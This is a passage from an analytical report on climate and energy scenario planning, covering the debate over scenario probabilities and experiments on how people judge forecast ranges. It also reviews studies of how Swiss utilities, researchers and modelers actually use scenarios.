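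Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had both worked on the scenarios, replied in *Nature* that July. As the IPCC (2007) later summarized their argument, climate change involves "deep uncertainty", in which researchers don't know or don't agree on the models, the values to put into them or how the parts interact. Probabilities that experts supply under those conditions may misrepresent how little anyone knows. Schenk and Lensink report that the two also argued that the driving forces can't be combined freely. Zero economic growth, for example, doesn't go with rapid technological change. An analyst who gave each driving force its own probabilities and drew from them separately would produce futures that make no sense.

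The second point seems to me to support careful probabilities more than none, if a report may be allowed an opinion.

Analysts can model how growth and technology depend on each other, then sample values for both together. It is harder to justify a probability for the world economy of 2100, because nobody can check it against a record of similar cases.

Nakicenovic returned to the argument with Lempert and colleagues in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (2004). They add that officials tend to believe whichever expert probabilities suit their own values, so a published consensus might settle less than Schneider hoped. They propose starting with the policies on offer, running each through thousands of cases to look for the conditions under which it does badly, and only then asking how likely those conditions are. Suppose policy A beats policy B whenever climate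 sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, is more likely to be above 3.5°C than below it. Officials can then argue about that one fairly narrow question without having to agree on the probability of anything else.

Schneider wanted probabilities to help users, but they would also have let people test the IPCC fairly, by checking a stated 80 percent range against outcomes. The IPCC instead described the scenarios in words. Its summary calls the 40 scenarios "equally valid", and the body of the report treats them as "equally possible". The organizers later defended the main ones as "equally sound" but denied that this meant equally likely.

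Schenk and Lensink think the scenarios were obviously not equally plausible. In several of them, income per person in some regions grows by more than 3 percent a year for a century, a pace they say no economy had kept up for even fifty years. They would have labeled such a scenario "extremely optimistic" without attaching numbers. That label is easy to write and would have warned readers, but it is too vague to score against the actual outcome.

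*Global-Change Scenarios* takes a middle position. It finds the case for assigning probabilities strongest when a set of scenarios mainly projects one number, and weakest when the scenarios are detailed stories about whole societies. The IPCC's developers began with stories and refused probabilities for that reason, but then put most of their effort into emissions figures, which were also what most users took from the scenarios. This assessment seems right, and it means Grübler and Nakicenovic had a better defense of the stories than of the emissions range.

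### Whether detailed stories narrow the range people consider

In a 2008 paper with David Keith, Morgan makes a more basic objection to scenarios. They argue that detailed stories without probabilities often narrow people's sense of what could happen, whereas developers say that stories widen it. People judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can imagine it, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. Each added detail makes a story easier to picture, so the story seems more probable even though it has become less probable. Readers also find it harder to think of other routes to the same result.

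For example, a planner might read a vivid story in which electric cars double the demand for power. She now takes doubled demand seriously, but only as a result of electric cars. If sales of those cars disappoint, she may relax and not notice that air conditioning and data centers could double demand too.

Morgan proposes dropping the stories and listing every development that might make the quantity high, then every one that might make it low, and having critics revise both lists repeatedly. The planner would get a wider range and several reasons for each end of it. The result would probably be duller to read, which matters because senior managers have to read it.

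If Morgan and Keith are right, a set of scenarios meant to open people's minds would instead have made them too sure that the future would fall within its range, which would undermine the developers' main defense. But this is a psychological claim that has to be settled by experiments. Even Morgan's own center, in a workshop note, asks participants whether the concern is "overblown".

Scenario planners have mostly replied by defending plausibility as a standard in its own right. Derbyshire, in *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning*, bases the defense on the economist G. L. S. Shackle, who proposed judging a possibility by how surprised a person would be if it happened. Probabilities have to add up to 100 percent, so adding a fourth possibility to a list of three means taking some probability away from the first three. Degrees of surprise have no fixed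 total, so four futures can all be unsurprising, and a planner can admit that there may be a fifth that nobody has thought of.

This explains well why planners avoid percentages, but they can still be wrong. If something happens that they would have called astonishing, they misjudged something. It also doesn't answer Morgan and Keith's complaint, since a vivid story could distort people's sense of surprise just as easily as their sense of probability.

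Ramirez and Selin (2014), in *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning*, are less interested in keeping the two concepts separate. They think such "infertile distinctions" have hurt the field and look for ways to soften them, though they call their own propositions tentative. Their approach would at least let a scenario developer tell a story and also say roughly how likely its main result is.

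### Scenarios that change the outcome

Some opponents of assigning probabilities to scenarios argue that people react to a published scenario and so change the future it describes. A scenario is self-defeating if the reaction prevents the outcome and self-fulfilling if the reaction helps bring it about.

Suppose a country will be 10 gigawatts short of electricity in 2035 if nobody reacts, and that companies build 0.8 gigawatts of new plant for every gigawatt of shortage in a published scenario. If an agency publishes a shortage of 10 gigawatts, companies build 8 and the real shortage is 2. The agency's figure is far from the outcome, but publishing it helped the country avoid most of the shortage.

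It could have published an accurate number instead. It would need a shortage *p* for which *p* = 10 − 0.8*p*, which gives about 5.6. Companies would build about 4.4 gigawatts, the shortage would come out exactly as published, and the country would be much worse off than with the inaccurate scenario. So a reaction doesn't make accuracy impossible, at least when the agency knows how strong the reaction will be. It does mean that the most accurate scenario may not be the most useful one. (An agency that exaggerated on purpose would presumably find companies reacting less each time.)

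The assumption test applies easily to the first version. The agency assumed that nobody would build more plants. Because somebody did, the claim is untested. The danger is that anyone who publishes a gloomy scenario can say afterwards that the warning worked. We should believe this only with evidence that companies read the scenario, that they built plants because of it, and that a re-run without those plants still produces a shortage.

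*Global-Change Scenarios* doubts that people's reactions to scenarios often have a large effect on world emissions. Scenarios would have to influence their users very strongly, and those users would have to influence the whole world's emissions. The report also questions why this worry should apply only to scenarios with probabilities, since people can react to scenarios without them too.

It argues that the danger is greater when governments use scenarios to choose their own climate policy. Developers might leave very high emissions out of a set because they expect governments to act. A city planning its sea defenses can reasonably use that set. But it can mislead a government into concluding that no action is needed, when the developers left out the higher emissions because they assumed governments would act.

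Self-fulfilling scenarios cause the opposite problem, because coming true is poor evidence that their developers understood the subject. If investors build gas terminals because an agency's outlook showed rising demand, and cheap gas then raises demand, the agency may have understood little about the market. Some practitioners want this kind of influence. Morgan quotes a 2001 handbook chapter by W. Larry Gregory, who recommends using scenarios to raise people's expectation that an event will occur and to commit clients to act. Morgan calls the passage very troubling and almost certainly true. A developer who uses scenarios that way can't easily defend them by saying they weren't predictions.

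### Predictive, decision and learning success

If accuracy is sometimes the wrong standard for scenarios, they need another. Garry Brewer, a Yale professor who reviewed *Global-Change Scenarios*, complained that people who design and use scenarios, especially those with scientific training, commonly fail to separate prediction from discovery. Hulme and Dessai (2008), in *Predicting, deciding, learning*, distinguish three standards. A scenario has predictive success if the future turned out as it described, decision success if people went on to make good decisions, and learning success if it engaged people and helped them learn, whether by making it or reading it.

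Hulme and Dessai apply these standards to the national climate scenarios that the UK published between 1991 and 2002. Hulme had a stake in the result, since he was the first author of the last set, Hulme, Jenkins and colleagues (2002), *Climate Change Scenarios for the United Kingdom*. He still found fault with the series on the predictive standard. Dessai and Hulme (2008), in *How do UK climate scenarios compare with recent observations?*, compared average temperatures in central England for 1961–1990 and 1978–2007. The region had warmed faster than in most of the scenarios, particularly in summer. Natural swings in the weather could explain part of the difference, so it isn't clear how much of it came from errors in the climate models.

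How much it matters that the real outcome fell outside the scenarios depends on how they are used. *Negotiating future climates for public policy* (Hulme and Dessai 2008) includes teaching, motivating people, and practical work such as engineering design among the uses of scenarios. A teacher can still explain climate change with a scenario that warms too slowly, but an engineer deciding how much summer heat a railway must withstand needs a more accurate one. For the engineer, judging a scenario by the decisions it supports therefore also means judging it as a prediction. The UK's next exercise moved further toward prediction, and *The Myopia of Imperfect Climate Models* (2013) describes its aim as making high-resolution forecasts.

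A scenario can hardly fail the decision standard as currently stated, because a sensible decision can turn out badly and a developer can always say that the decision was good at the time. The standard needs a particular decision and some idea of what the user would have done without the scenario. Morgan suggests working backwards from the decision and asking whether it would change if the prediction did. A temperature one degree above the predicted range does no harm if the engineer would lay the same rails for anything up to several degrees above it, but it is serious if the rails buckle at half a degree above.

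Lempert and colleagues say a critical reviewer should ask which plausible models, values and alternative strategies the analysts neglected that might make the chosen strategy vulnerable. If the analysts told the engineer that her rails were safe but left out a plausible summer that would buckle them, they failed her, even if their scenarios were not predictions. If nobody could reasonably have thought of that summer, the criticism is much weaker.

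The learning standard is easier to meet and to abuse, because participants nearly always learn something from a workshop and organizers can usually find a few who enjoyed it. But participants can also come away with false beliefs, and if Morgan and Keith are right, engaging stories may be especially likely to produce them. A developer could test the scenarios properly by asking managers for their own range of outcomes before and after they read them. If the second range is narrower and no new information justifies the change, the scenarios have failed at what Shell and others say they are for.

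## Controlled experiments on how readers take scenarios and ranges

Critics say that readers plan as if a scenario set's range marked the limits of what can happen, and that readers who later see an outcome outside the range will conclude that the set was wrong. Developers say that scenarios make people consider more possibilities and choose more carefully. The experiments support the critics fairly well on how people judge a range afterwards, and the developers to some extent on decisions. None of them directly tests whether people plan within a published range.

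### Judging a range after the outcome

Teigen, Løhre and Hohle (2018), in *The boundary effect*, asked people who knew the outcome how correct a range forecast had been. In one of the five experiments, 248 Americans recruited online read about a river that geologists expected to flood. Geologist A gave a 50 percent probability that the water would extend 4 to 7 kilometers, and Geologist B gave a 90 percent probability that it would extend 2 to 9. The participants then learned how far the water had gone (2, 3, 8 or 9 kilometers, depending on their group) and rated both geologists from 1, completely wrong, to 7, completely correct. All four distances lay outside A's range and inside B's or at its edge. B's average rating was 6.06 and A's was 3.17.

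The two geologists hardly disagreed. If the possible distances follow a bell curve centered on 5.5 kilometers, with half the probability between 4 and 7, then about 90 percent of it lies between 1.8 and 9.2, which is almost exactly B's range. A had also said, in effect, that the water was as likely to end up outside A's range as inside it. The participants had noticed the percentages, since 87 percent of them thought B was more certain, but they still marked A down when the water ended up outside A's range.

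The outcome's position within a range made little difference to how people rated the forecaster. In another experiment, 180 Norwegian psychology students rated a hydrologist who had said that a lake would most likely rise by 20 to 60 centimeters. Their ratings were about the same whether it rose by 40, 50 or 60 centimeters, and much lower when it rose by 70. They also trusted his future forecasts less after the 70-centimeter rise. Ratings of a colleague who had forecast a single figure, 40 centimeters, fell steadily as the outcome moved away from that figure.

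A closer central estimate also didn't make up for a range that missed the outcome. Teigen and colleagues gave 170 other students either a wide flood forecast of 2 to 8 kilometers, with 5 as the most likely value, or a narrow one of 5 to 7, with 6 as the most likely. The water reached 8 kilometers, and students rated the wide forecast as more correct even though the narrow one's most likely value was closer. Students who did well on a numeracy test distinguished even more sharply between the two, so being good with numbers probably doesn't prevent this judgment.

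People thus seem to apply something like a coverage test without being told to. This gives scenario developers conflicting incentives, because a narrow range looks more expert at publication, but a wide one looks better later if the outcome falls outside the narrow one. In the first experiment, about 250 online participants compared two forecasts of a lava flow, one of 25 to 35 kilometers and one of 5 to 55. Before they knew the outcome, 88 percent thought the geologist with the narrow range was more certain, and 87 percent thought he had the more advanced models. After learning that the lava had flowed 45 or 55 kilometers, they rated the geologist with the wide range as much more correct.

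However, people don't always prefer the range that contains the true value. Teigen and colleagues describe an older experiment in which Yaniv and Foster told participants that the air distance between Chicago and New York is 713 miles. Ninety percent then preferred an estimate of 730 to 780 miles, which is wrong, to one of 700 to 1,500, which is right but nearly useless. Participants were choosing the estimate they liked better, not rating accuracy, but the result suggests that readers might forgive a scenario set for a narrow miss if its range was informative.

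The larger difficulty is that all the ranges in these experiments were forecasts. Participants read that an expert "predicts" a flood, and they judged the expert by that prediction. The results apply to scenarios only if readers also take scenario ranges as forecasts, which critics claim and developers dispute.

### What the word "can" changes

The last of the five experiments comes closest to testing a disclaimer. Teigen and colleagues told 195 students that experts expected a lake to rise by 20 to 60 centimeters. The students filled in the number that each of two hydrologists would give, one for how much the lake "will most likely" rise and the other for how much it "can" rise. Half wrote 40 for "most likely", and 79 percent wrote 60 for "can". The students then learned the outcome and rated both statements.

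Students rated the "most likely" statement as less accurate as the outcome rose from 40 to 70 centimeters. They rated the "can" statement highly at 60, as expected, but they also rated it as reasonably accurate at 70, which was above the top of the experts' range, so the sharp drop in ratings at the boundary had disappeared.

This favors the developers, because it shows that wording can change how people judge a miss. Readers might judge a report less harshly if it says emissions "can" reach some level than if it calls the same number a maximum. But in the experiment the word stood right beside the number, and a disclaimer near the front of a long report is easier to overlook. The students were also rating a single top value, which most of them had chosen themselves, rather than somebody else's range.

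Forgiveness after the event doesn't help someone who has already planned badly, either. An engineer who reads that a lake can rise by 60 centimeters may well build a wall for 60. Teigen and colleagues report from earlier work that one group asked for the temperature rise that "can" occur and another asked for the "maximum" both picked the highest value in a family of climate projections. "Can" made that value seem more likely than "maximum" did. So using "can" may protect the developer's reputation without changing the reader's upper limit.

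### Whether "plausible" means more than "probable"

Many developers say that choosing scenarios for their plausibility allows for more extreme futures than probability would. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, tested that belief. (Derbyshire had earlier defended plausibility with Shackle's theory of surprise, so he was testing an idea he had some sympathy for.)

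They recruited 264 native English speakers with university degrees through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The participants studied diagrams of the causes that might push UK house prices or English Covid deaths up or down. Some diagrams had more causes and links than others. Everyone saw the current figures, £264,244 for the median house price and 2,989 for monthly deaths. They then gave a high and a low value for house prices one year later and for deaths six months later. The question asked for a "surprising", "plausible" or "probable" value, depending on the participant's group. The average distance between the high and low values was as follows.

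| Word in the question | House prices, simple diagram | House prices, complex diagram | Covid deaths, simple diagram | Covid deaths, complex diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprising | £174,251 | £212,619 | 39,935 | 10,120 |
| Plausible | £100,123 | £82,857 | 4,032 | 10,739 |
| Probable | £66,413 | £85,378 | 5,123 | 5,172 |

Two columns in the original paper's tables have the wrong labels. They hold people's average high and low estimates, but are labelled as the differences between those estimates and the current figure. For "surprising" house prices with the simple diagram, the two numbers are £365,776 and £191,525, and the range in the table is £174,251, which is the first minus the second. If the numbers were differences from the current figure, the range would be their sum, about £557,000. The mislabelling doesn't affect the ranges.

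For house prices, "surprising" clearly produced wider ranges than the other two words. The ranges for "plausible" and "probable" were much closer to each other in width, at about £91,000 and £76,000 averaged across the two diagrams. The abstract reports no significant difference between these two words, but the results section reports one for house prices (*p* = 0.039).

That value fits a one-tailed test, which counts only a difference in the direction the researchers predicted. A two-tailed test, which counts a difference in either direction, would double it to about 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The difference comes entirely from the simple diagram. With the complex diagram, the "plausible" range was slightly narrower than the "probable" one. This is weak evidence that the words differ in meaning, but it doesn't prove that they mean the same thing. Derbyshire and colleagues chose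 a sample size suited to medium effects and could easily have missed a small one.

We should be equally strict about Covid deaths, where the difference between "surprising" and "plausible" has a one-tailed *p*-value of 0.030, or 0.06 if doubled for a two-tailed test. With the complex diagram, "surprising" didn't widen the range. With the simple diagram, the standard deviation was about three times the average, so a few people must have given enormous numbers. The evidence that "surprising" widens ranges therefore comes mostly from house prices.

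At the end, participants rated how well 11 descriptions, such as "likely to happen", fitted the word they had been given. The "surprising" group grouped the descriptions of plausible and probable outcomes together. The other two groups separated them, though not always as the literature on plausibility would suggest. So people can tell the words apart to some extent, even if this has little effect on the numbers they choose.

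These participants produced ranges, so they resemble scenario writers more than readers. If professional scenario writers respond similarly, a set of scenarios built from plausible extremes covers little more than what its writers think probable. An outcome outside the set would then be evidence against what they expected, even though they never published a forecast. But planners who use this method normally ask for the two most extreme outcomes that are still plausible, while the experiment asked only for "a plausible high value" and a low one. Leaving out "most extreme" probably made the ranges narrower.

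The experiment also doesn't show that planners should follow Derbyshire and colleagues' recommendation to ask for surprising values. People asked for a surprising number will give a more extreme one because that is what the word means. Their wider ranges will include more outcomes, but arbitrarily doubling any range would do the same.

### Whether reading scenarios widens people's own ranges

In *Multiple scenario development* (Schoemaker, 1993), two experiments tested how scenarios affect the ranges people put around their estimates. The participants were MBA students who forecast things they knew about, such as a company's profit margin or market share. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) reports that the students gave wider ranges after using scenarios, which is what scenario developers would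 hope for.

Schoemaker attributes the benefit to one bias counteracting another. The conjunction fallacy makes a detailed story seem more probable than one of its parts, which can lead an overconfident manager to take an extreme outcome seriously. Morgan and Keith fear that the same bias will lead readers to neglect other possibilities, and both effects could occur in the same reader.

In *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) had 186 psychology undergraduates read one scenario, two or none, and then forecast a quantity, such as world population or the murder rate in Chicago, over the next fifty years. Reading any scenario made them more confident in their forecasts. Those who read two conflicting scenarios were no less confident than those who read one, which suggests that publishing alternative scenarios may not make readers more humble.

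Phadnis and colleagues describe the two studies as reaching contrary conclusions. The studies may conflict less than that, because Kuhn and Sniezek measured both confidence and subjective uncertainty. People's confidence in their forecasts rose after they read scenarios, while their subjective uncertainty, meaning the spread of values they thought possible, depended on the number and type of scenarios they had read. For example, a student might think that world population in fifty years will be between 9 and 12 billion, and rate her confidence at 4 out of 10. After reading two scenarios, she might widen her range to 7 to 14 billion and raise her confidence to 7, because she now has reasons for both ends.

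The studies also differed in design. Schoemaker had no control group, according to Phadnis and colleagues, so his students might have widened their ranges because they were answering a second time or had guessed the exercise's purpose. The students also knew more about their topics.

*When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental* (Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal, 2019) reports a later experiment in which 68 business students at Bilkent University in Turkey forecast next week's demand for six phones and tablets. A control group saw only graphs of the past 20 weeks' demand. Two other groups saw the same graphs and also read a best-case and a worst-case scenario for each product, written in mild language for one group and strong language for the other. The researchers had generated the demand figures at random around a constant average of 125 units, so 125 was the best possible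 forecast.

Students without scenarios missed the right number by 16.9 units on average, compared with 24.3 for those given mild scenarios and 23.4 for those given strong ones. The scenarios did not significantly change overconfidence. The researchers used each student's stated chance of being within 5 percent of the right number to work out the standard deviation the student had in mind. The true standard deviation was 12.5 units for some products and 25 for others, but the students' answers implied 5 or 6 for both, whether or not they had read scenarios.

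Goodwin and colleagues think that the students favored whichever scenario agreed with the latest point on the graph. If demand had just risen above average, the optimistic scenario seemed to explain the rise, and the students discounted the pessimistic one. In the researchers' statistical model, for the less variable products, each unit by which the latest figure exceeded the average added 1.06 units to the forecast without scenarios and about 1.5 with them. The students nevertheless liked the scenarios and rated their usefulness for forecasting above 4 out of 5, so participants' satisfaction is evidently poor evidence that a scenario exercise has taught them anything true.

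The design put scenarios at a disadvantage, though, because demand was random and nothing in the stories, such as good reviews or trouble with a supplier, could affect it. Any student who took the stories seriously was likely to do worse. In a real company, news of a supplier dispute would be useful. The finding on overconfidence is more troubling for developers, because readers failed to allow for more variation after seeing both a good and a bad case.

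Earlier studies of business forecasting had similar results. Goodwin and colleagues describe a 1987 experiment by Schnaars and Topol in which optimistic, pessimistic and middle scenarios made people more confident in their sales forecasts but no more accurate. In *Scenarios as channels of forecast advice*, Önkal, Sayim and Gönül (2013) gave people past data and a model's forecast, along with a best-case scenario, a worst-case scenario, both or neither. Here too, scenarios raised people's confidence when they gave their forecasts as ranges.

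Two further experiments looked at how one scenario affects the reading of another. In *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting when assessing the implications of worst- and best-case scenarios* (Goodwin, Gönül and colleagues, 2019), people forecast product demand or a stock index on the assumption that a given scenario came true. Some had seen only that scenario, and others had also seen its opposite. People who had seen both gave more extreme forecasts, higher for the best case and lower for the worst, and were more confident in them. The opposite scenario should have made no difference, because the forecasts assumed that it had not happened.

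This is a mixed result for a developer. Putting opposite scenarios side by side pushes people's estimates further apart, but the participants had no better reason for their more extreme views or their greater confidence in them, because reading the worst case had taught them nothing new about the best one. The wider spread of estimates may still look like the broader thinking that scenarios are supposed to encourage.

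### What people decide after reading scenarios

Developers can reply that scenarios are meant to improve decisions, whatever their effect on people's ranges. *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (Gong, Lempert and colleagues, 2017) provides the best experimental support for this reply. Participants recommended a strategy for managing a fishery while balancing several goals under great uncertainty about the future. They used a software tool that offered a large set of options. One version presented scenarios and the other forecasts.

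Both groups explored the options in much the same way, but the scenario group more often chose robust strategies, which performed well across the full range of uncertainties. This seems to be largely because they paid more attention to the worst cases. The experiment grew out of a project on a slightly different idea, that scenarios help people restructure a decision by designing additional, more adaptive options. Earlier research and practice had suggested this, according to the Center for Research on Environmental Decisions' *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*. Because both groups explored the options similarly, the fishery results suggest that the benefit lay in how people chose between them.

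This experiment is good evidence that labeling and presenting something as a scenario rather than a forecast can change what people do, which is hard to reconcile with the view that everyone reads scenarios as forecasts. But the experiment counted a strategy as robust if it did well across the uncertainties in the tool, so it can't show how the scenario group would have done if the fish stock had collapsed in a way the tool left out. Attention to bad cases would probably have given them some margin of safety, though it might have left them worse off if the stock had done well.

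Phadnis and colleagues studied people with far more experience, in workshops on real investments in US freight transport. The participants, invited by the host agencies for their knowledge of the region, included company owners, transport executives and government planners. Each expert first recommended for or against investments such as highways, rail lines and port facilities over a 30-year horizon. The researchers then assigned each expert to one of three or four scenarios, partly at random. The experts discussed that scenario in the morning and gave their recommendations again. In the afternoon they saw all the scenarios and gave their recommendations a third time.

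The workshops did not change the experts' confidence overall, because increases in some judgments offset decreases in others. At an ocean port, confidence averaged 81 percent both before and after, although 69 percent of the 285 individual judgments changed. At a state transport department, 55 percent of 343 judgments changed, again with no clear change in overall confidence.

The direction of the changes depended partly on the scenario. Of all the judgments that changed after the morning session at the port, 47 percent became more favorable and 53 percent less favorable. For investments that suited the expert's scenario, 63 percent of the changed judgments became more favorable. For investments that the group thought wasteful in its scenario, 69 percent became less favorable. The questions were about what the agency should do, not what would make sense if the scenario came true, so a single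 scenario seems to have influenced experts' views on a real decision, much as a forecast would.

The evidence is weaker than it looks because the experts' own votes determined which investments counted as useful in their scenario. After a morning of discussion and a custom-made video, some of them may also still have been reasoning as if the scenario were real. Even so, the result should worry a developer whose scenarios reach readers one at a time, as when a newspaper reports only the most dramatic one.

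Seeing the whole set of scenarios had the more welcome effect of shifting recommendations toward flexible strategies. In the third workshop, at a federal agency, 27 experts chose between four investment strategies, ranging from committing to specific projects to leaving the money flexible. After they saw all the scenarios, the share of recommendations for the least flexible strategy fell from 65 to 50 percent, while the share for the third, more flexible strategy rose from 12 to 23 percent. A flexible plan is less vulnerable if the outcome falls outside the set, so this shift supports the developers' idea of preparedness.

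The study by Phadnis and colleagues is weaker support than the fishery experiment, though. It had no control group, because the agencies wanted every expert's advice. The questionnaire pointed out which strategies were more flexible, and a day of discussion without scenarios might have had a similar effect. The significance test treated 351 recommendations from only 27 people as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

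### Anchoring on a published range

None of the experiments described here tests anchoring directly by showing people a scenario range and measuring how far their estimates move toward it, and none varies the disclaimer while keeping the scenarios the same. The critics' central claim, that people plan within a published range, therefore rests on indirect evidence.

Some of that evidence is fairly suggestive. The freight experts moved toward the scenario they had been given. Goodwin and colleagues mention a common explanation for overconfidence, which is that people start from the value they think most likely and don't move far enough from it when they give a range. A prominent central scenario could have the same effect. The boundary experiments show that people treat the ends of a range as meaningful even when they are arbitrary. Teigen and colleagues cite research in which some people thought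 all values inside a range were equally probable, which may make the probability seem to drop suddenly at the edge.

Other results are evidence against anchoring. The MBA students gave wider ranges after using scenarios. In the contrast experiments, estimates moved away from an opposing scenario, whereas an anchor would have pulled them closer. However, those experiments varied whether people saw an opposing view of the future, and a numerical range could affect people differently.

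A direct test would be quite easy to design. Researchers could show one group a scenario range for solar capacity in 2040 of 40 to 100 units and another group a range of 40 to 160, then ask everyone for the highest value they would plan for. If the groups answered 110 and 140 on average, raising the top of the range by 60 units would have raised people's own limit by 30, a pull of one half. The researchers could repeat the test with a disclaimer beside the range. A pull still near one half would mean the disclaimer had done almost nothing, while a drop to one tenth would give the scenarios' developers a good answer to their critics.

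The pull alone wouldn't show that readers had made a mistake, because someone who knows little about solar power should learn something from an expert agency's range, even if the agency disclaims prediction. The researchers would also have to check how often people's own limits went beyond the published limit, and by how much. In the example, the two groups plan for different amounts. The first allows 10 units above the published range and the second stops 20 units short of its top, so only the second behaves as if the range covered everything worth planning for.

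### Students, online volunteers and professionals

Apart from the freight study, the samples in these experiments were mostly students or people recruited online. Derbyshire and colleagues defend online samples by citing a comparison of 20 survey experiments, which produced similar results with online volunteers and with representative samples of the population. That defense is reasonable for conclusions about the general public, but much less helpful for conclusions about an energy ministry's analysts, who have their own models and may have read the same agency's outlook for a decade.

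Experience could make professionals less susceptible. Someone who has seen solar power exceed the range in several editions of an outlook may stop trusting the top of that range, while a student who reads about one imaginary flood has no such record to learn from. The freight experts who had been most certain of a judgment were the least likely to change it after reading a scenario. They changed about 36 percent of those judgments, while the port experts changed 71 percent of theirs overall. Part of this gap may come from the scale, since an expert who is already completely certain can't become more certain.

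But professionals, unlike students, also have outside reasons to rely on a published range, such as a regulator who will accept it without further argument. An experiment can't measure that pressure when participants have nothing at stake, and even the freight experts didn't have to answer for the investments they recommended. A 20-minute questionnaire also can't show what happens when colleagues discuss a scenario for months.

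Derbyshire and colleagues estimate that a proper test of a full scenario exercise would need several hundred motivated and knowledgeable participants working in matched teams for several days. They think the difficulty of arranging this may be the main reason so little experimental research exists. Testing a disclaimer on professionals should be far easier, because they could read a range and write down their own in a few minutes.

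## Interviews, surveys and records of how scenarios are used

Some professional users know that scenarios aren't forecasts, and others think they should be. Both groups can use scenarios in similar ways, because people who don't believe in a scenario may still put its numbers into their plans if nobody is likely to question the source.

### Swiss utilities

The most detailed evidence about companies comes from Braunreiter, Marchand and Blumer (2023), in *Exploring possible futures or reinforcing the status-quo?*. They interviewed 22 representatives of 20 Swiss electricity utilities in the spring of 2019. The industry association gave them a list of people with a known interest in scenarios, so the interviewees probably knew more about the subject than the industry as a whole.

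Nine of the 22 interviewees thought a scenario should come with some indication of its likelihood. Others objected that probabilities would go against the "what if" reasoning behind scenarios. One interviewee at a large utility thought readers should assign the probability themselves, and wanted enough detail about the scenario's development to do so. Gould has roughly this kind of reader in mind when he leaves the choice between the IEA's scenarios to others.

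People who ask for a scenario's probability have noticed that the report doesn't give one, so the nine weren't necessarily mistaking scenarios for forecasts. But Braunreiter and colleagues also found that many interviewees had trouble with the idea of several futures without probabilities. A large minority seem to have wanted something closer to a forecast than the developers were offering.

The interviewees also used far fewer scenarios than they knew about. On average they could name nine scenario studies, but 13 had used three or fewer, and only two had used more than ten. Among international publications, the IEA's *World Energy Outlook* was the most popular, followed by the scenarios of Shell and BP. Most interviewees chose scenarios by publisher. They assumed that every publisher was biased, but this didn't bother them much as long as they knew the direction of the bias.

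Many then judged a scenario's credibility by whether its results matched their expectations. This was common at utilities without their own modelers. Sometimes the expectations were well founded. Several interviewees distrusted the Swiss energy office's scenarios for assuming plentiful electricity imports while relations with the European Union were getting worse. Still, readers who accept only the scenarios that match their expectations won't learn much from them. In his dissertation, *Contested Futures*, Braunreiter (2020) adds that most utilities were more likely to refer to scenarios of gradual change than to scenarios of radically different futures.

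This complicates the critics' argument that a published range limits what people plan for. Suppose the available studies put a future electricity price between 40 and 200 euros. A manager who expects about 50 picks three studies that give 45, 50 and 60. If the price reaches 150, the published scenarios pass a coverage test, but the manager is still unprepared because he narrowed the range himself. Braunreiter and colleagues cite the European price spikes that followed Russia's attack on Ukraine as a reason to consider a wider range of futures, but they did their interviews three years earlier, so they can't say how these utilities coped.

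One interviewee at a large utility did use scenarios the way Shell recommends. The company tested its strategy against extreme scenarios because it thought it could manage everything else.

Five other interviewees took data from scenarios for their own calculations, and two used scenarios to develop strategies or business plans. (According to the paper's text, each purpose mattered to only one or two people, which doesn't match its list.) A sales figure has the same effect on a company's model whether its source calls it a forecast or a scenario. A company that runs its model with only one scenario's figure, rather than exploring several, is using that scenario as a forecast. The interviews don't show whether the five used one figure or several, and nobody compared what they said with the plans themselves.

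### Researchers who pass scenarios on

Academics may make this mistake too. For an earlier study, *Understanding the Role of Scenarios in Swiss Energy Research* (2016), Braunreiter, Wemyss and colleagues held 13 interviews with 19 energy researchers, some of whom developed scenarios themselves. They showed each research group eight Swiss scenario studies. Eleven of the 13 groups had used *Energy Perspectives*, the official study commissioned by the Swiss energy office. At most two groups had used each of the others. Most users of the official study cited only one of its three scenarios, the one with the government's planned measures.

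They chose it for reasons other than its quality. One researcher said the choice was strategic, because people usually ask no further questions about official data. The same person said the group used the study "blindly", because everyone knew it as the reference case. Another thought Greenpeace's modeling was pretty solid but wouldn't cite it, since it "would just not look serious". Evidently, people can rely on a scenario in print without believing or even understanding it.

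Braunreiter and colleagues distinguish "divers", who want to understand the data and assumptions under a scenario, from "sailors", who refer to its results in a general way. Most of the researchers fall somewhere between. A general reference can be harmless, because a researcher who cites a scenario to show that solar power deserves study needs only a rough order of magnitude. One interviewee said that 5 percent more or less of the market made no difference. But some sailors didn't know that a scenario study normally contains several scenarios, and someone who knows of only one can hardly treat it as one possibility among others.

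The developers in the group were clear that they weren't forecasting, but users without modeling skills kept asking for information a forecaster would provide. One wanted to know which interval was most likely. Another was astonished that studies drew energy demand up to 2050 as a thin black line, and thought it would have been more honest to draw a band that widened over time.

Since officials read what these researchers publish, Braunreiter and colleagues worry that misplaced confidence in a scenario's numbers could affect energy policy. That is plausible, but they didn't trace any number from a scenario through a paper to a law. Other evidence about officials is also thin. A workshop report from the Tyndall Centre (2026), a British climate research center, says that energy scenarios have long shaped what policymakers consider feasible, which is almost exactly what the critics claim. But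 the project behind the report compared more than 80 old British scenarios with what happened, which can't show what ministers thought feasible at the time.

Schmidt-Scheele (2020), in *‘Plausible’ energy scenarios?!*, draws on psychology, linguistics and philosophy to propose a theory of why readers take some scenarios seriously and discard others. In her theory, how plausible a scenario seems to a reader depends on its story and internal structure, the credibility of its source and methods, and the reader's own worldview and style of thinking. A scenario has to seem plausible before anyone will use it, but that alone isn't enough.

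The emphasis on publishers and prior expectations in the Swiss interviews fits this model fairly well. If the model is right, two groups have to accept a scenario, first the developers who decide whether to include it and then the readers. Readers could still skip a scenario like Ridgway's Pearl Harbor even if a developer included it.

### What modelers believe about their own results

Perhaps some developers encourage the misreading by trusting their results too much. Bock and Pfenninger-Lee (2025), in *Rarely pure and never simple*, surveyed 166 people who work with energy and climate models. They recruited through an open online call, so the results describe only the people who answered.

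The answers fell into two groups. The smaller group, 59 people, tended to agree that modelers can get to the objective truth, rating the statement 4.1 on average on a scale from 1 to 5. The other 107 people rated it 2.4 on average. Respondents also split almost evenly, 67 to 75, over whether the same tools give consistently precise results in different situations.

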